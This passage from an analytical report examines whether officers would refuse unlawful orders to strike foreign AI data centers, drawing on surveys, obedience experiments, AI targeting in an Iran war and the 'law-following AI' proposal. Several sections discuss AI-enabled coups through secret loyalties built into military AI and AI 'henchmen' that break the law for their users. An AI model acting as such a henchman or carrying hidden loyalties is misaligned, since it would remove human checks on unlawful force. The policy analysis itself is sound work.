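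Nobody in the table is reported to have lost a job for refusing an order. Press accounts connect only Holsey and McGee to legal doubts about an operation, and there are other possible explanations for both departures. Caine tried and failed to persuade Hegseth to keep McGee and another Joint Staff director, Lieutenant General Doug Sims. A recently retired officer who had worked with Caine told CNN that senior leaders were unhappy about the removals but accepted them as part of civilian control.

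That officer is right about the law, since a president may choose his generals. But the removals can still discourage dissent, even if none of them punishes a refusal. When the reasons are vague, a commander cannot tell whether a legal objection, a frank intelligence estimate or a friendship with the wrong person will end his career, so it is safest to say less. Baumgartner and colleagues warned of this fear of retaliation in October 2026, the same week that Sylvia's dismissal became public.

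Kruse's removal may be the most relevant to attacks on AI infrastructure. There is no proof that he was removed because of his agency's assessment of the Iran strikes. But an intelligence chief who was asked how close a rival is to having a dangerous model would remember his removal. A mistaken attack could easily begin with an estimate that nobody wanted to contradict.

### Was there an order that officers had to refuse?

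Defenders of the officers can argue that the duty to refuse never applied under current law. The orders came through the chain of command with approval from the Office of Legal Counsel, and subordinates may presume that an order is lawful unless it is obviously illegal. Maurer criticizes the strikes, but his example of the drone operator supports this argument. On this reading, the absence of refusals is unsurprising. Southern Command's doubts reached the secretary, he disagreed, and the commander left, which is roughly how civilian control is supposed to work.

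Critics reply that the result was a long series of unlawful killings. If most experts are right, American forces have illegally killed about 250 people over fifteen months. Lawyers objected before the first of those deaths. The senior officers with reported doubts retired early, and the chairman's lawyer advised that an officer who received an unlawful order should consider retiring. None of this stopped the campaign, and it is hard to see what objection short of refusal would have.

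The defenders seem to have the better legal argument about most of the boat strikes and the decision to attack Iran. But their argument should worry anyone who relies on the duty to refuse unlawful orders as a safeguard. The administration turned what had been a matter for the Coast Guard into an arguable act of war by declaring an armed conflict and obtaining a secret legal opinion. A president could do something similar before a strike on a foreign AI company by describing its work as part of an attack on the United States.

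The critics have the better argument about the two men who survived the first missile on September 2. The legal opinion that smugglers were lawful targets could not make it lawful to kill people who were shipwrecked and no longer fighting. The officers in charge could see the survivors on video and reportedly had about 40 minutes before the second strike, enough time to ask a lawyer or send for a rescue. A crew launching missiles at a data center would not be able to see the people inside.

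## What do surveys and experiments show about willingness to refuse?

Most American service members say they know they must refuse some orders, but far fewer say they would refuse a particular unlawful one. Most senior officers surveyed think it can be right to disobey even a lawful order, yet few say they would do so openly. No study appears to have examined whether a general would recognize an unlawful strike order that government lawyers had approved.

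### What active-duty troops say

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty troops. Its director, the political scientist Charli Carpenter, and the doctoral student Geraldine Santoso describe the results in Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty*. The best-known result, as UMass Amherst (2025) puts it, is that 80 percent of the troops understand their duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them. Nine percent said they would "obey any order", another 9 percent did not know, and 2 percent had no comment. The 80 percent appears to be everyone who did not give one of those three answers.

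That count is generous. The lab asked troops to describe unlawful orders in their own words. About a quarter wrote that they must disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional. Just over 40 percent gave examples, most often harming civilians, which 26 percent mentioned. But 8 percent wrote about immoral orders, and a soldier who refuses an order only because it is immoral can be convicted. The answers show what troops think the rule is, but don't show whether they could apply it to a doubtful order.

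The numbers were much lower when the lab listed specific acts and asked which were so obviously unlawful that troops would have to disobey. According to OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), 45 percent chose shooting unarmed civilians (as happened at My Lai), 43 percent starving a civilian population, 37 percent torturing prisoners, and 35 percent firebombing a city. Some respondents may have ticked only a few items on a long list, so the results don't show that the other 55 percent would shoot civilians.

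The lab also ran an experiment within the survey. It asked some troops at the outset whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, and 69 percent said yes, compared with 56 percent of those who first had to think and write about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

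These effects suggest that a military lawyer who brings up the law just before a decision could change some people's answers. A legal opinion approving the strike might well have the opposite effect, but the lab work did not test that.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. In a separate survey that month of 750 veterans and active-duty troops, 44 percent said they would take part in the nuclear bombing of a city and 42 percent said they would refuse, according to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*. The remaining 14 percent chose "other", and some of them said their decision would depend on whether an enemy had used nuclear weapons first or on whether they trusted the president's motives.

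Some troops in the larger survey who were willing to disobey said they would confront their superiors, but others imagined asking questions, creating diversions, deserting or "becoming violently ill". Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases and found that one soldier's disobedience makes it easier for others to disobey, and that open refusals work best. In a secret strike, though, few officers would learn that a colleague had refused.

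Carpenter does not claim to have predicted whether troops would really disobey, which she calls "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

### Are the most committed soldiers more likely to refuse?

A survey of more than 700 American paratroopers in the late 1970s suggests that commitment to the military makes soldiers more obedient in general but less willing to commit crimes. According to Maurer, the most committed soldiers, who tended to have higher rank and be more satisfied with military life, were the most likely to agree with obeying legal orders, even immoral ones. They were unlikely to agree with obeying definitely illegal orders, such as orders to take part in war crimes.

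This result is mildly encouraging about generals, who are presumably as committed to the military as anyone. It also implies that they would carry out a lawful attack on a data center even if they thought it was a terrible mistake. But the survey is almost fifty years old and covered only paratroopers. It specified which orders were illegal, so they did not have to work that out themselves.

### What future generals say about resigning and disobeying

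Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* describes an anonymous survey of 221 students at three of the five American war colleges, which train officers for senior posts. The students answered between August 2020 and May 2021. Nearly all were lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents with about 20 years of service, and roughly three-quarters were in the Army.

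Just over 87 percent of the officers surveyed thought that a top officer could sometimes disobey a lawful but immoral or unwise order and still be loyal to a higher good. About 60 percent cared more about changing the policymaker's decision than about avoiding harm to relations between the military and civilian leaders. Peter Feaver's principle that civilians have a right to be wrong evidently has limited support among these officers.

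The researcher then described several orders as lawful but contrary to the officer's best advice and asked how likely the officer would be to resign.

| Order | Likely or very likely to resign |
|---|---|
| Use the military to support one faction during civil unrest | 55% |
| Target the families of suspected terrorists in war zones | 52% |
| Detain all citizens originally from "high-threat countries" | 43% |
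| Use interrogation methods that resemble torture | 39% |
| Fight an unnecessary war with unachievable aims | 36% |

The war in the last row is the closest to a preventive strike on an AI project. It produced the fewest likely resignations, at 36 percent, although another 24 percent of officers saw an even chance that they would resign. The 36 percent is probably too high for a real strike, because the question described the war as unnecessary and unable to succeed. A commander ordered to bomb a Chinese data center would have to reach that conclusion alone, while the president insisted that the danger was urgent.

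When asked what they would do before resigning or being fired, about 66 percent of the officers supported going around the chain of command to influence the outcome, and about 35 percent supported deliberately delaying the order. In Milburn's much smaller survey, a similar share, one third, preferred indirect methods. Only about 15 percent of the officers in the larger survey were inclined to disobey and then resign publicly or wait to be fired, while 53 percent preferred to resign without publicity.

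The sample may overstate how willing senior officers are to disobey. Fewer than one in five students at the three colleges answered, and those with strong opinions about disobedience may have been more likely to take part. Most colonels never become generals, and presidents can choose the more compliant ones for promotion. The researcher also acknowledges that critics could point to Trump's first term, when no prominent officer resigned in protest.

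### Does opposing a war lead to refusal?

The Iran war is a useful test of how much troops' personal opinions matter. In September 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 156 serving members of the military for Common Defense, a progressive veterans' group. *Plurality of active-duty service members oppose Iran war* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026) reports that 48 percent opposed using the military in the war, 16 points more than supported it. The margin of error would be about 8 points even for a random sample of that size. But if the result is even roughly right, many troops disapproved of the war while their units went on fighting it.

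The pollsters also questioned 431 veterans and 144 relatives of serving troops. A majority of the whole sample supported the strikes on alleged drug boats, which most expert commentators consider illegal. Respondents may have disagreed with the experts, not known about the legal objections, or not cared. People can accept that troops must refuse unlawful orders and still approve of an operation that most experts consider unlawful.

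The public mostly supports refusal in principle. In the German Marshall Fund's *Survey* of October 2026, Carrie Lee and Loren Voss report that 76 percent of 2,800 Americans, half of them veterans, thought it appropriate for a senior military leader to refuse an order the leader knew was unlawful. This wording leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is judging whether an order is unlawful.

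Support for refusal also depends on who is president. YouGov's *Military Orders* (2025) asked 1,108 American adults what a service member should do about an order they believed was illegal. Among Republicans, 53 percent favored following it if it came from Donald Trump, but only 29 percent if it came from Joe Biden. The gap was smaller among Democrats, with 10 percent favoring obedience to Trump and 17 percent to Biden.

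If officers think this way too, some might refuse a strike order from one president but carry out the same order from another. The war college survey cannot show whether officers think this way, because the colleges took part only on condition that the researcher not break down answers by demographic group, including political party.

### Laboratory experiments on cadets and privates

Surveys record what people say they would do, but experimenters can give people an order and see whether they obey. In Stanley Milgram's famous experiments, 65 percent of volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has adapted the method for military trainees, using milder shocks.

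Much of her work concerns the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of one's own actions. She measures it indirectly by having participants press a key, hear a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimate the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they acted voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) let participants earn money by giving another person painful shocks. Participants sometimes chose freely and sometimes followed an experimenter's orders. The study compared 38 junior officer cadets with 39 civilian students. The civilians' sense of agency fell when they followed orders. The cadets' sense of agency did not, apparently because it was already low when they chose freely. The results were the same whether a military officer or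 a civilian gave the orders.

The team then compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency than the privates when they could choose freely, but it weakened when they followed orders, as it had for the civilians. The senior cadets' brains also responded more strongly than the privates' to the tone after each key press, even under orders. The researchers interpret this as fuller processing of what their action had caused.

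Caspar and colleagues think training officers to be accountable may explain the difference. That would support the idea that officers are better placed than enlisted troops to question orders. But the team compared different people at different stages instead of following the same people through training, and someone with a stronger sense of agency may still not refuse an order.

Passing orders on may also weaken officers' sense of responsibility. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim. Their sense of agency fell both when they were ordered to give shocks as agents and when they gave those orders as commanders. A combatant commander both receives orders and gives them. The volunteers were not generals, so this is only a hint that nobody in a chain of command may feel fully responsible for a strike.

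In a later experiment, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) measured refusal among 53 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and 56 civilians. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and watched live video of another person's hand. In each of two sessions, an experimenter ordered the participant 80 times to shock that person and 40 times not to. Each shock earned the participant five cents.

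The cadets refused somewhat less often than the civilians. In one session, 62 percent of cadets and 75 percent of civilians refused to give a shock in at least a tenth of the trials. In the other, the figures were 66 and 71 percent. Every cadet refused at least once, and six refused more than 90 percent of the time. Five civilians but no cadets often gave shocks when told not to. Cadets who felt worse about hurting the other person tended to refuse more.

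The researchers told all participants beforehand that they were free to ignore the instructions, because nobody in the pilot studies had disobeyed in the scanner. Commanders get no such reminder with a strike order, so the pilot results may be more realistic. The comparison with civilians is also flawed because cadets could not keep extra earnings. Their money went to a charity of their choice, and some may have found it easier to give a shock for a good cause.

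### What no study has measured

Maurer wrote in January 2026 that no study or survey had examined what leads a soldier who is not a lawyer to judge an order lawful or unlawful. The Massachusetts lab came fairly close by asking troops how they would recognize an illegal order. More cited international law than American law. But people can name a standard without knowing what would sway them in practice.

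Maurer suggests, from his own experience of receiving orders and advising on them, that soldiers are less likely to question an order if it comes from someone far above them, if the task is routine, or if they trust the superior's judgment. That trust includes assuming that the superior has had legal advice.

An order to bomb a Chinese data center would come from the top of the government, and officers who assumed that lawyers had approved it would probably be right, since the Justice Department would probably have done so. But no American commander would consider an attack on China routine. Nobody has tested whether the novelty of such an order would outweigh the lawyers' approval.

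The gap matters when people cite the survey results as reassurance. Defense One included the four-in-five figure in its October 2025 report on the boat strikes. But the troops carrying out those strikes were acting under a secret legal opinion, and the survey included no question about what troops would do in that position.

Researchers could better measure officers' willingness to refuse by giving war college students a target folder, a strike order and thirty minutes to respond. Some of the orders would be unlawful, and half the folders would include a Justice Department memo approving the strike. The researchers could then compare how often students with and without the memo noticed and objected to the unlawful orders. The students would know it was an exercise, but they would have to recognize the unlawful orders themselves.

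The colleges might not agree to it. One dean said in October 2020 that staff worried about "politically motivated reprisals" if a study of dissent identified their institution. Two of the five colleges did not let their officers take part.

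## Who would carry out an attack on AI infrastructure, and could they refuse?

An attack on AI infrastructure could involve from a handful of people to several thousand, and few of them would know enough to recognize an unlawful order. The president and a small group of advisers would know why they wanted a data center destroyed, but the people who launched the missiles or ran the malware might have only coordinates or code. AI already lets fewer people plan more strikes, so fewer people could object.

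The table compares five means of attack. The head counts are rough estimates based on public accounts of crews, units and past operations.

| Means | Uniformed people who must act | What they would probably know | Last point at which one of them could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers or cruise missiles | Two to five per bomber, or a small team on a ship, with hundreds or thousands in support | Coordinates, timing, weapon and perhaps a short description of the target | Release or launch, though a controller can redirect some missiles in flight |
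| Special forces | Several dozen raiders, plus aircrews | The building's layout and usually its purpose | At the site, until they destroy the equipment |
| Military cyber unit | A few dozen | Networks, accounts and the intended technical effect | Before an operator runs the code, and sometimes for months afterward |
| Intelligence agency | Possibly none | Only what each person's task requires | When the officer in charge gives the final approval |
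| Autonomous weapons | A few operators and a commander | The area and the type of target | Activation, unless the operators keep a working link |

### Bombers and missiles

Very few people drop the bombs, even in a large operation. More than 125 American aircraft took part in the June 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear sites, but seven B-2 bombers, each with a crew of two, carried all the heaviest bombs. General Dan Caine said afterward that very few people in Washington knew the timing or nature of the plan.

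Those 14 crew members had about 18 hours to think on the flight to Iran. They also knew what they were attacking, since Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow had been in the news for years. A crew sent to bomb an industrial park in northern China would depend on its briefing, and might be told only that the building was a military computing center. If one crew refused anyway, the others could carry out the attack without it.

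Crews that launch cruise missiles know even less. Planners on shore choose the route and aim point, and sailors load the data and launch on command. A controller can redirect newer Tomahawk missiles in flight, but someone would have to discover a mistake within an hour or two.

On the first day of the 2026 Iran war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, killing over 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* a preliminary military finding that intelligence maps did not show it had long ago become a school. The people who launched the missile would have had no reason to refuse unless they knew more about the building than the intelligence analysts did.

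### Special forces

Troops who raid a site see the target for themselves. About two dozen Navy SEALs entered Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011 after rehearsing on a replica. Some have said they first guessed they were going to Libya, but their commanders told them the real target weeks before the raid.

A team sent to destroy chips or cooling equipment would need similar detail about the halls, the guards and the night shift. If the team found civilian engineers and no sign of military work, its leader could call off the attack. Special forces would therefore have the best chance of recognizing an unlawful order. But they are the least likely to receive one against China, because getting dozens of soldiers to an inland data center and out again would be extremely hard. A raid is more plausible if a rival trains its models in a small, poorly defended country.

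### Cyber units and intelligence agencies

U.S. Cyber Command planned its original force as 133 teams with about 6,200 people in total, or about 47 per team. One team, with help from intelligence analysts, might be enough to corrupt a training run. The work is easy to divide. One person finds a way into the network, another writes a tool that alters files without leaving traces, and a third runs it. The person writing the tool does not need to know that the files are training data or who owns them.

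People carrying out a cyber operation have more time to reconsider than those launching a missile strike. They may have access to the network for months before the damage matters, and an operator who learned more about the target could stop altering the data or try to restore it.

An intelligence agency could carry out an attack without anyone in uniform. American law requires the president to approve covert action in a written finding, which cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or a statute. The president must also inform the congressional intelligence committees, but can limit the notice to eight leaders of Congress in extraordinary circumstances. CIA officers are civilians outside the Uniform Code, so they can refuse an assignment or quit without facing a court-martial. They could lose their jobs and clearances, while a colonel who refused the same task could also go to prison.

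Agencies can also use people who don't know they are taking part. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid drones in trucks, had them driven deep into Russia, and launched them at bomber bases. The drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying, so they would have had no reason to refuse.

### Autonomous weapons

President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine used 117 drones in that operation, each with its own operator. Drones that could find a data center's generators and cooling units by themselves would need far fewer people. A commander and a few technicians might launch a hundred of them, and could then intervene only over a radio link, which the enemy would try to jam.

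The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons covers systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A missile that follows a fixed route to a fixed point is usually outside the definition, even though it may also be impossible to stop.

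*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new four-star command for unmanned systems to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, and plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. Establishing a new combatant command requires legislation. The command would mostly buy and field drones cheaply, so it may not direct many strikes itself.

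### Who knows the purpose of an attack

The armed forces deliberately divide up secret information. To see a plan, a person needs both a security clearance and a job that requires the information. This protects operations from spies and leaks, and a surprise attack on China would probably fail without it. It also means that perhaps no one below the top of the chain of command sees all the facts that would make an order patently unlawful.

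If the target were a Chinese AI campus, the president's advisers would know that their aim was to stop a commercial company from building a powerful model. Intelligence analysts would know how weak the evidence of military use was. The Justice Department's lawyers would know only the facts officials chose to give them. The combatant commander would see the target file and the legal opinion, the air planners would see the aim points, and the pilots would have coordinates and a time.

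An officer could ask for more information, but a superior could answer that the officer had no need to know. The Air Force board that considered Major Harold Hering's question about nuclear launch orders gave him that answer.

### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

American forces used AI on a large scale to choose targets in Iran. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the software combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map, where AI models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user selects a target, compares the aircraft and missiles that could reach it, and orders the strike from the same screen. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said people had previously moved this information by hand among eight or nine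 systems.

According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before it existed. That is one target every 86 seconds. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. By the White House's count, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days.

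Maven also reduces the number of people involved in targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 were probably doing clerical work, but each time one of them passed a file to another, someone had a chance to notice that something about a building looked wrong.

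In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) estimates that properly reviewing just 500 recommendations in a day, at 15 to 30 minutes each, would take officers 125 to 250 hours. That would occupy 16 to 32 reviewers across three shifts, not counting commanders and lawyers. Buzatu notes that public reporting does not describe a review system on that scale, but accepts that one may have existed.

We can't tell from the number of strikes in a day how long anyone spent reviewing them. The United States had been assembling forces for weeks, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets well before the war. AI could even give reviewers more time. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If commanders used the time saved to examine each target more closely, officers would be better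 able to spot an unlawful strike. In Iran, commanders appear to have used much of that time to hit more targets. The Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor.

Critics worry most about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House told a newspaper that approving targets could become a formality. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Israeli operators in Gaza often spent as little as 20 seconds on a target recommended by AI. In September 2026, witnesses also warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

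The strike on the school in Minab is weak evidence for this concern. It is unclear whether AI played any part in it, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause.

Buzatu writes that to exercise real judgment, a reviewer needs to know the basis for the recommendation and how uncertain it is, and needs enough time, the authority to say no, and a record of the decision. An officer with 20 seconds to review a target may have the authority to reject it, but has almost nothing to base a rejection on.

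A single peacetime strike on a Chinese data center would get far more scrutiny than this, because the data center would be the only target and the strike might start a war. But in the opening days of a war, a data center could be one of a thousand targets. The reported bombing of two data centers in Tehran came on the sixth day of the Iran campaign, and nothing public indicates how long anyone spent reviewing those targets.

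### What happens when AI replaces the people who might refuse

Maven recommends targets, but people still order the strikes. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, considers what would happen if AI could do nearly all the work of soldiers and officials. Even dictators need many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could replace them, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

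The three describe several ways this could enable a coup. A head of state could deploy military AI that is openly loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the armed forces later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan and to develop weapons. Davidson discusses both open and secret loyalty as routes to a coup in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

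The same reasoning applies to an attack abroad. A president would need to automate only the work of the analysts, planners and operators who would otherwise learn about the operation. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that eventually nobody will be left "to refuse or slow-roll" unlawful orders. It says other institutions are unlikely to fill the gap. AI companies often cannot see how governments use their models because the contracts forbid them to keep the data. Legislatures often lack access and expertise.

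People can restrain leaders without refusing orders. Lawyers get plans changed, officers tell members of Congress or journalists what they have seen, and a president may never give an order that he expects his generals to resist. AI systems that simply obeyed would provide none of these restraints, so replacing people with them would remove a check on leaders, even though American officers have hardly ever refused an order to use force.

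### The proposal for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal instructions. It defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. The agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. The paper contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its user and the risk seems worth taking.

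In one of their examples, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. An AI adviser passes the order directly to the team, which hacks the candidate's self-driving bus and steers it off a bridge. In a human chain of command, several officers would have recognized this as murder and feared prison, which would not deter an AI henchman.

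In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose imposing legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. They stress that an agent must obey the law even when instructed to break it. Agents would have to follow the most important laws, such as the Constitution and the core of criminal law, but could sometimes take actions whose legality was uncertain. Before deploying an agent in a sensitive government job, officials would have to show that it follows the law.

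A law-following AI agent could have advantages over a pilot or a programmer, because it could read the whole target file and the relevant law in minutes and would have no career to protect. But commanders could divide the work among agents, as they do among people, so that each saw only part of it. An agent given false intelligence about a building would be no better able to judge whether a strike was lawful than the crew that fired at Minab.

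A law-following AI agent would also need a way to resolve doubtful legal questions. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict what a court would decide, but they admit that many rules binding the executive branch never reach a court. This is a serious problem for military orders, because American judges usually decline to rule on whether a war is legal. The method would work better for an order to kill researchers, which courts would recognize as a crime. A law-following agent might well obey an order to corrupt a Chinese company's training run, since that is probably not a crime under American law.

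In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that research on AI alignment undermines the assumption that anyone can build lasting legal compliance into AI. O'Keefe and colleagues concede part of this, writing that current training methods frequently fail and offer no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will follow the law, which is one reason they want tests before deployment.

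### Would a machine's refusal take power from elected leaders?

A president can replace one general who refuses an order, but if the same AI model did most of the military's planning, it might refuse everywhere at once and leave the country unable to carry out an elected president's order. Whoever trained the model would have something close to a veto over the commander in chief. A judge might have one too, because, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, a single ruling could change how every law-following agent interprets the law.

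In a related dispute in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for "any lawful use" and kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS reports that Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. Anthropic had set the restrictions itself, and some of the uses they ruled out may have been legal.

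O'Keefe and colleagues answer that this is a reason to build AI around the law instead of a company's values. Elected legislators make the law, and courts have procedures for settling what it means. LawAI, a research institute, makes a similar case in the proceedings of a 2025 workshop, noting that no list of moral principles has authority comparable to the law's. On this view, a refusal takes no power from the president, who never had the authority to order a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges drawn at random from around the country could decide disputes, so that no single judge controls the system.

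These replies are persuasive for an order to murder a political rival but much weaker for a strike whose legality is disputed, because somebody has to decide which reading of the law the machine follows. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to reject the president's own interpretation. If an agent had to accept every Office of Legal Counsel opinion, it would add little protection against a president whose lawyers had approved the attack. A sensible compromise might be for agents to refuse only patently unlawful orders, as officers must, and to report doubts about other orders to a human commander, but most plausible strikes on data centers would then go ahead.

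The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, leaves some room for law-following AI but gives the government firm control over it. Military AI must comply with applicable laws, and the memorandum defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective". But the systems must also be steerable, meaning people can shape their internal behavior so that the systems pursue the objectives they are given. Companies must not be able to disable or significantly alter a system without the government's approval, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, have assessed the memorandum.

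Under these rules, the Pentagon could ask for a model that refuses illegal orders, but it could also retrain one whose refusals it disliked. An American requirement to refuse such orders also wouldn't apply to China's systems. Chinese law imposes a duty to obey orders in wartime, with no exception for unlawful ones, so a Chinese agent that faithfully followed that law would have to obey unlawful orders too.

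## Does relying on refusal prevent mistaken attacks or create new dangers?

Relying on refusal would probably prevent few mistaken attacks, because a president can replace officers who refuse and a mistaken order can look lawful. It could also cause mistakes if leaders who fear refusal promote compliant officers or stop sharing information with those who might refuse. A refusal is most likely to help by delaying an attack long enough for someone to find the error.

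### The arithmetic of refusal

A simple calculation, using probabilities invented for illustration, shows how much depends on the president's power to replace people. Suppose that any officer ordered to help bomb a Chinese data center has a 30% chance of refusing. That is a high estimate, since American officers have hardly ever refused an order to use force.

If the attack needs four irreplaceable officers, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. At least one officer therefore refuses, and blocks the attack, about 76 percent of the time.

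Now suppose that only one post matters, perhaps the combatant commander's, and that the president can dismiss anyone who refuses and try up to four officers in turn. The attack fails only if all four refuse, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8 percent. The officers are as willing to refuse as before, but the president now needs only one to agree.

| Who must comply | Calculation | Chance that officers block the attack |
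|---|---|---|
| Four irreplaceable officers, deciding independently | 1 − 0.7⁴ | 76% |
| Four irreplaceable officers who all follow one legal opinion | 0.3 | 30% |
| One post, with up to four officers tried in turn | 0.3⁴ | 0.8% |
| Four posts, with up to four officers tried in each | 1 − (1 − 0.3⁴)⁴ | 3% |
| Four posts, with time to try only two officers in each | 1 − (1 − 0.3²)⁴ | 31% |

A real strike is probably closest to the last two rows, since several people must act and the president can replace most of them. A president with a week can keep looking for a willing officer, while one who thinks a rival is hours from a breakthrough may have time to replace each officer only once.

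The 76 percent figure also assumes that the officers decide independently. If all four accept the same opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, they all comply or all refuse, and the chance of a block falls to 30 percent. If they follow the opinion half the time and decide independently the other half, the chance is about 53 percent. The real figure would probably be lower than either, because a president can wait for a favorable opinion before giving the order, and that opinion would make each officer less likely to refuse. VanLandingham similarly writes that, in wars Congress has not approved, the executive branch's legal reasoning would produce "superficially lawful" orders that the military would find hard to disobey.

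Agreement among officers can also block the president. If an order is so plainly criminal that each officer would refuse it with probability 0.9, a president who tries four officers in turn will be refused by all four about 66 percent of the time. An order to kill civilian researchers might meet that much resistance, but an order to bomb the building at night, supported by an intelligence file and a legal opinion, almost certainly would not.

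### An order can be lawful and mistaken

An attack is mistaken if the president would not have ordered it had he known the facts. If a strike on a data center is mistaken, the likely reason is that the building does no military work or that the rival is years away from the breakthrough the president fears. Lawyers reviewing the strike would check whether the building does military work, but they could do little to determine how close the rival is to a breakthrough.

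The missile strike on the girls' school in Minab shows that legal review can miss even an error about a building. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, sometime between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the rest of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the building became a school with blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, reportedly used that label to produce coordinates without checking it against recent images.

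Just Security concludes that a legal review based on the old label would not have exposed the error. The United States also treats an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military. Nobody could probably have reasonably believed this about the school, which was visible in commercial satellite images. But an officer who saw only the target file had no reason to refuse the order.

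Other people did have the information. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst recorded in 2019 that the site had changed, but used a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites anonymous sources who say senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets.

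In July 2026 the Pentagon said that its investigation of the school strike was continuing (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, and President Trump said in June that he did not think the missile was American. If the reports about the warnings are right, the military could have prevented the strike without anyone disobeying an order, provided that the analyst's note reached the people choosing targets and the commanders took the warnings seriously.

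Just Security suggests that if investigators can trace the failure to update the data to a particular service member, prosecutors could charge dereliction of duty, which covers negligence. They would not need to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. This part of military law may be more useful against mistaken attacks than the duty to refuse, because it gives officers a reason to check the facts before they approve a target.

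### Twenty orders, five of them mistaken

Suppose that over many years presidents order 20 attacks on AI projects, and that all 20 look equally lawful to the officers who receive them. Five are mistaken and 15 are justified, meaning the intelligence is right and the danger is real. Officers with legal doubts refuse 30 percent of the orders, and nobody replaces those officers. Since they can't tell mistaken orders from justified ones, they stop an average of 1.5 mistaken attacks and 4.5 justified ones.

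| Check | Mistaken attacks carried out | Justified attacks carried out | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Officers refuse 30% of all orders | 3.5 | 10.5 | 25% |
| Intelligence review that stops 60% of mistaken attacks and 10% of justified ones | 2 | 13.5 | 13% |

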